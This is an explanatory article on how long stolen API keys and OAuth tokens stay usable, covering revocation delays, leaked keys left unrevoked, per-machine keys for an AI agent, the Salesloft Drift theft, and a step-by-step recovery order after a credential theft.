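The exposure time of a stolen credential is

T = min(L, d + c + p)

where L is the credential's remaining lifetime when the thief copies it, d is the time until the owner detects the theft, c is the time the owner takes to decide to revoke it, and p is the time the revocation takes to reach all the service's servers. If the credential never expires, L is infinite and T depends entirely on the owner and the service.

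The thief who took METR's model key used it for three weeks. Credentials for OpenClaw's cloud workers last ten minutes, or 1/3,024 of that time. The table gives estimates of what the thief could have spent if METR's key had expired sooner, assuming a constant rate of spending and no way to get another key.

| Credential | Longest exposure | Credits used at the thief's average rate |
|---|---|---|
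| METR's key | Three weeks | $600,000 |
| Key that expires after a week | Seven days | $200,000 |
| One-hour token | One hour | $1,190 |
| Ten-minute token | Ten minutes | $198 |

Almost all of METR's three weeks passed before it detected the theft. METR explains that its staff were used to heavy usage and to spurious errors from the models they test, so neither looked suspicious. Its usage dashboard didn't show data on rate-limited requests to every user, and the credits were free, so there was no bill to notice. METR has since set up monitoring for unusual key use and shortened the lifetimes of its credentials. Shorter lifetimes help even if the monitoring fails, because a stolen key expires whether or not anyone notices the theft.

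### When a thief can get another token

A short token lifetime helps much less if an intruder stays on the machine. METR's attacker had added their own SSH key to the server. If the server had received a new ten-minute token whenever the old one ran out, the attacker could have logged in and copied each one, collecting 3,024 over the three weeks.

If r is the time until the owner ends the intruder's ability to get new tokens, the exposure time becomes

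T = r + L

where L is now the remaining lifetime of the last token. With ten-minute tokens and an intruder who stays for three weeks, T is three weeks plus up to ten minutes.

A thief who copies the refresh token for the developer's mail may not need to stay on the machine, unless the mail service requires some other proof. Some services replace the refresh token each time a program uses it. If the thief and the agent both have the same token, the second attempt to use it reveals the theft, and the service can cancel the whole grant.

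It therefore matters where the developer keeps the credential that renews the others. An agent that works around the clock with ten-minute tokens needs 144 of them a day. If a broker on another machine requests them, an intruder can no longer get new ones once the developer cuts the agent's machine off from the broker. If the refresh token is on the agent's own disk, the intruder can copy it and use it elsewhere, so the short access tokens add little protection.

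### Why revocation can take effect late

An API key is usually an entry in the service's records, and deleting the entry revokes the key. But a large service keeps copies of its records on many servers, and a server may accept the key until its copy is updated.

Leon (2026) measured this delay for the security company Aikido in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials, Leon created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The deleted keys worked for between about 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Google meanwhile told users in its console that a deleted key could no longer be used to make requests.

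Access also ended unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. In a second experiment, machines in the United States and Europe had a median success rate of about 49% over the whole period, compared with 22% for a machine in Asia. A thief could improve their chances by choosing where to send requests from. Leon could not tell whether sending requests faster would have extended the delay, so the longest possible delay may exceed 23 minutes.

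A thief spending at the rate that produced the $82,000 Gemini bill could run up charges of up to about $660 in 23 minutes. Google first closed Leon's report without planning a fix, but reopened it on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug. Two of Google's other credential types stopped working much sooner, so Google's size doesn't seem to make the long delay unavoidable.

| Credential | Measured delay after deletion |
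|---|---|
| Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes |
| Newer Gemini API key | About 1 minute |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds |
| AWS access key | About 4 seconds |

The AWS figure comes from 2025 research by Eduard Agavriloae, which Leon cites. Four seconds was long enough to create new credentials with a deleted key. Such a short delay hardly matters for a key that can only read a map, but it can matter a great deal for one that manages a cloud account.

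*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way to revoke an OAuth token. A program sends its token to the authorization server, which invalidates it. Under the standard, the token becomes invalid immediately, though in practice the change may reach some servers before others. If the program revokes a refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, if it can revoke them. If it can't, a stolen access token works until it expires.

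The program that holds the token makes the revocation request, so the developer can't rely on it if an intruder controls the program. The developer can instead remove the program's access in the mail account's settings. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request that would revoke all of a user's tokens at once and make the user sign in again. It would suit someone who doesn't know which token leaked, but it would also disconnect every other program they use.

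Revocation is hardest for self-contained signed tokens. The issuer writes the user's identity, the permissions and the expiry time into the token and signs it, so a service can check it quickly, without contacting the issuer. But as API Evangelist (2026) explains, the signature proves only that the issuer made the statement and nobody has altered it, not that the issuer still wants the service to honour it. A service that checks only the signature and contents will accept the token until it expires, even if the issuer has disabled the user's account. Tying the token to a second key, as DPoP does, doesn't solve this problem.

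A service can't tell from a signed token alone whether it has been revoked early. The service can ask the issuer about every token, which loses much of the speed of checking tokens locally, or regularly download a list of revoked ones. If it downloads the list every five minutes, a revoked token may work for up to five minutes longer. The issuer can also retire its signing key, but that invalidates every other token signed with it.

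An administrator can't delete a cloud role's temporary keys from a thief's computer. On AWS, the administrator can instead add a rule to the role that refuses any keys issued before a certain time. AWS warns that changes to permissions can take several seconds or longer to affect requests.

Deactivating a long-lived cloud key may not end access that a thief has already obtained with it. CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* describes intruders who used a stolen key to start a separate temporary session. The session kept its permissions after the owner deactivated the key. CrowdStrike therefore advises attaching a deny-all policy to the compromised user. If the thief has a key for the account's root user, which has full control, containment is much harder and may be impossible.

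### Leaked keys that nobody revokes

Propagation takes minutes at worst in these measurements, but many owners of leaked keys never revoke them. GitGuardian searches public code on GitHub for secrets and, where the service allows it, tests whether they work. In January 2026, it retested the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier.

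| Year of leak | Share still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

If the years are comparable, owners invalidated 23% of these secrets within the first year and only another 13% over the next three. An owner who doesn't act soon after a leak will probably not act for years.

GitGuardian's summary describes the 64% as a share of all secrets leaked in 2022, which is too broad. The retest covers only secrets that worked when GitGuardian first tested them, so it leaves out those their owners had already revoked, and passwords and private keys that GitGuardian could not test. The description of the retest gives no sample size. GitGuardian also estimates that about 10% of valid secrets could do little harm. Still, none of these limits seems likely to make the problem small.

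Detection doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since GitGuardian automatically emails people who publish a secret and sent 2.5 million such alerts in 2025. The company thinks owners hesitate to revoke a key because the same key is often in build systems, container images and several repositories, so revoking it could break something. When owners hesitate, c in the formula can last for years.

The company that issued a credential can sometimes revoke it when the owner doesn't act. In research with Google, GitGuardian found that leaked private keys matched about 2,600 website certificates that were still valid in September 2025. It sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% replied. The authorities that had issued the certificates revoked them after the researchers got in touch.

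### One key per machine

A shared key makes the decision to revoke harder. In the running example, the laptop and the second machine have the same cloud key. If the developer revokes it, the thief loses access, but so do the agent and any program on the laptop that uses the key. The log doesn't show which copy the thief used, so the developer has to replace the key on both machines, and may be putting the new key on the machine that leaked the old one.

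Now suppose each machine has its own cloud key:

| | Shared cloud key | One key per machine |
|---|---|---|
| What the log shows | Someone misused the developer's key | Someone misused the second machine's key |
| What stops after revocation | The thief, the agent and the laptop's programs | The thief and the agent |
| Where to look for the leak | Both machines | The second machine first |
| Where to install a new key | Both machines | The second machine |

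Separate keys can also shorten the exposure. Suppose the developer notices the theft after six hours, the night before they need the laptop's key to publish a new version of their software. With a shared key, they might wait another 12 hours before revoking it, which would bring the exposure to about 18 hours. With separate keys, they have little reason to wait, and the exposure ends after about six hours. The drawback is that the developer has to manage six credentials instead of three for the three services.

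How to separate the keys depends on the service:

- **Code host:** The developer can create a second token under the same account and name it after the agent's machine.
- **Mail service:** The developer should connect the agent as a separate program. If both machines use the same program, removing its access in the account settings may disconnect both.
- **Cloud provider:** The developer should create a separate cloud user for each machine. Two keys for one user are not enough, because the deny-all policy that CrowdStrike recommends would block both.

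South also recommends giving an agent that works independently its own credentials and audit trail, and letting its owner revoke the credentials promptly when the agent no longer needs them. If the developer stops using the second machine, they can then revoke its keys immediately without checking what else might break. If the machines shared keys, the developer would be tempted just to turn off the second machine, leaving working keys on its disk.

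### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, an attacker stole OAuth tokens from Salesloft's Drift chatbot and used them to reach hundreds of other companies' data. The tokens gave Drift access to its customers' accounts at Salesforce and other services, so the attacker did not have to break into each company separately.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June. They downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user, set up automated workflows, and used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens to search for secrets. The attacker then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connected services.

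Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), who work for Google, report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. They believe the main aim was to find more credentials, because the attacker searched the stolen data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for the data service Snowflake. The attacker later deleted the query jobs, but this didn't affect the logs.

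On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This ended the attacker's access without any action from customers, though they had to sign in again to reconnect. Contacting each customer first would have left the tokens working for longer.

At first, Salesloft said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection. Larsen and colleagues now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

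By the time it took Drift offline on 5 September, Salesloft had replaced the client keys that Drift used to identify itself to other services. Salesloft says this invalidated all affected OAuth tokens. It could not revoke the API keys that some customers had used to connect Drift to other services, so those customers had to revoke them with each service themselves.

| Credentials held by Drift | First reported misuse | Revocation | Who had to act |
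|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth tokens for Salesforce | 8 August | 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce |
| OAuth tokens for Drift Email | 9 August | By 28 August | Google |
| Customers' API keys | None reported | Whenever each customer acted | Each customer |

The internet company Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of the attack on its Salesforce account. The attacker first logged in on 12 August, spent several days studying the account, and on 17 August copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. A ten-minute token would have lasted long enough for that theft. Short token lifetimes are better at limiting prolonged misuse, such as the spending on METR's key, than at preventing someone from quickly copying data.

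Drift's tokens were revoked three days too late to protect Cloudflare's data, and Cloudflare did not learn of the theft until 23 August. Revoking them also did not disable other keys in the stolen data. Cloudflare searched the stolen support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had presumably pasted in while asking for help. It replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them.

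The developer takes on a similar risk if a company that hosts their agent also stores their mail grant. An attacker could steal the grant from the company without accessing the laptop or the second machine, and the developer might depend on the company to notice the theft.

### What to do after a theft

Suppose the developer sees unfamiliar requests in the cloud account's log, made with the second machine's key. A reasonable order for the recovery is:

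1. **Disconnect the second machine from the network, but don't wipe it.** This stops the agent and prevents an intruder there from collecting new tokens. If it would take more than a minute or two, start with the next step.
2. **From a device that seems safe, revoke the mail grant and block the cloud user.** These come first because the mailbox can reset other passwords and the cloud user may be able to create new keys. Blocking the user means attaching a deny-all policy as well as deactivating the key.
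3. **Revoke every other credential on the machine.** This includes the code-hosting token and any keys in the repositories it could read.
4. **Remove anything the intruder added.** New SSH keys, cloud users, OAuth consents and mail-forwarding rules can all survive the revocation of the original credentials.
5. **Wait for the revocations to take effect, then check again.** Leon advises allowing 30 minutes for a Google API key and watching its usage during that time. An intruder could have used the delay to create something new.
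6. **Copy the disk and save the logs, then find out what the intruder read.** The developer should revoke any further keys in that data and warn other people whose keys or information it contains.
7. **Rebuild the machine from a clean installation, not from a full backup.**
8. **Create new keys for the rebuilt machine only.** They should have a narrow scope and an expiry date.

Revoking a stolen key before replacing it reverses the usual order. In routine maintenance, the developer creates the new key, switches every program to it and then revokes the old one, so nothing stops working. After a theft, that order would let the thief keep using the old key while the developer updated the programs. Cloudflare disabled the Drift connection first and reconnected its other services with new secrets over the following days.

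For a single developer, investigating before revoking is rarely worth the risk. It might reveal more about an intruder who doesn't know anyone has noticed, but the services' own logs usually remain available after revocation. Cloudflare could still reconstruct the theft from leftover logs after the attacker had deleted the export job.

Copying the disk preserves evidence that may exist nowhere else and that wiping would destroy. METR, for instance, stopped the compromised server and copied its disk. New keys come last because an intruder who still controls the machine can copy them as soon as the developer installs them.
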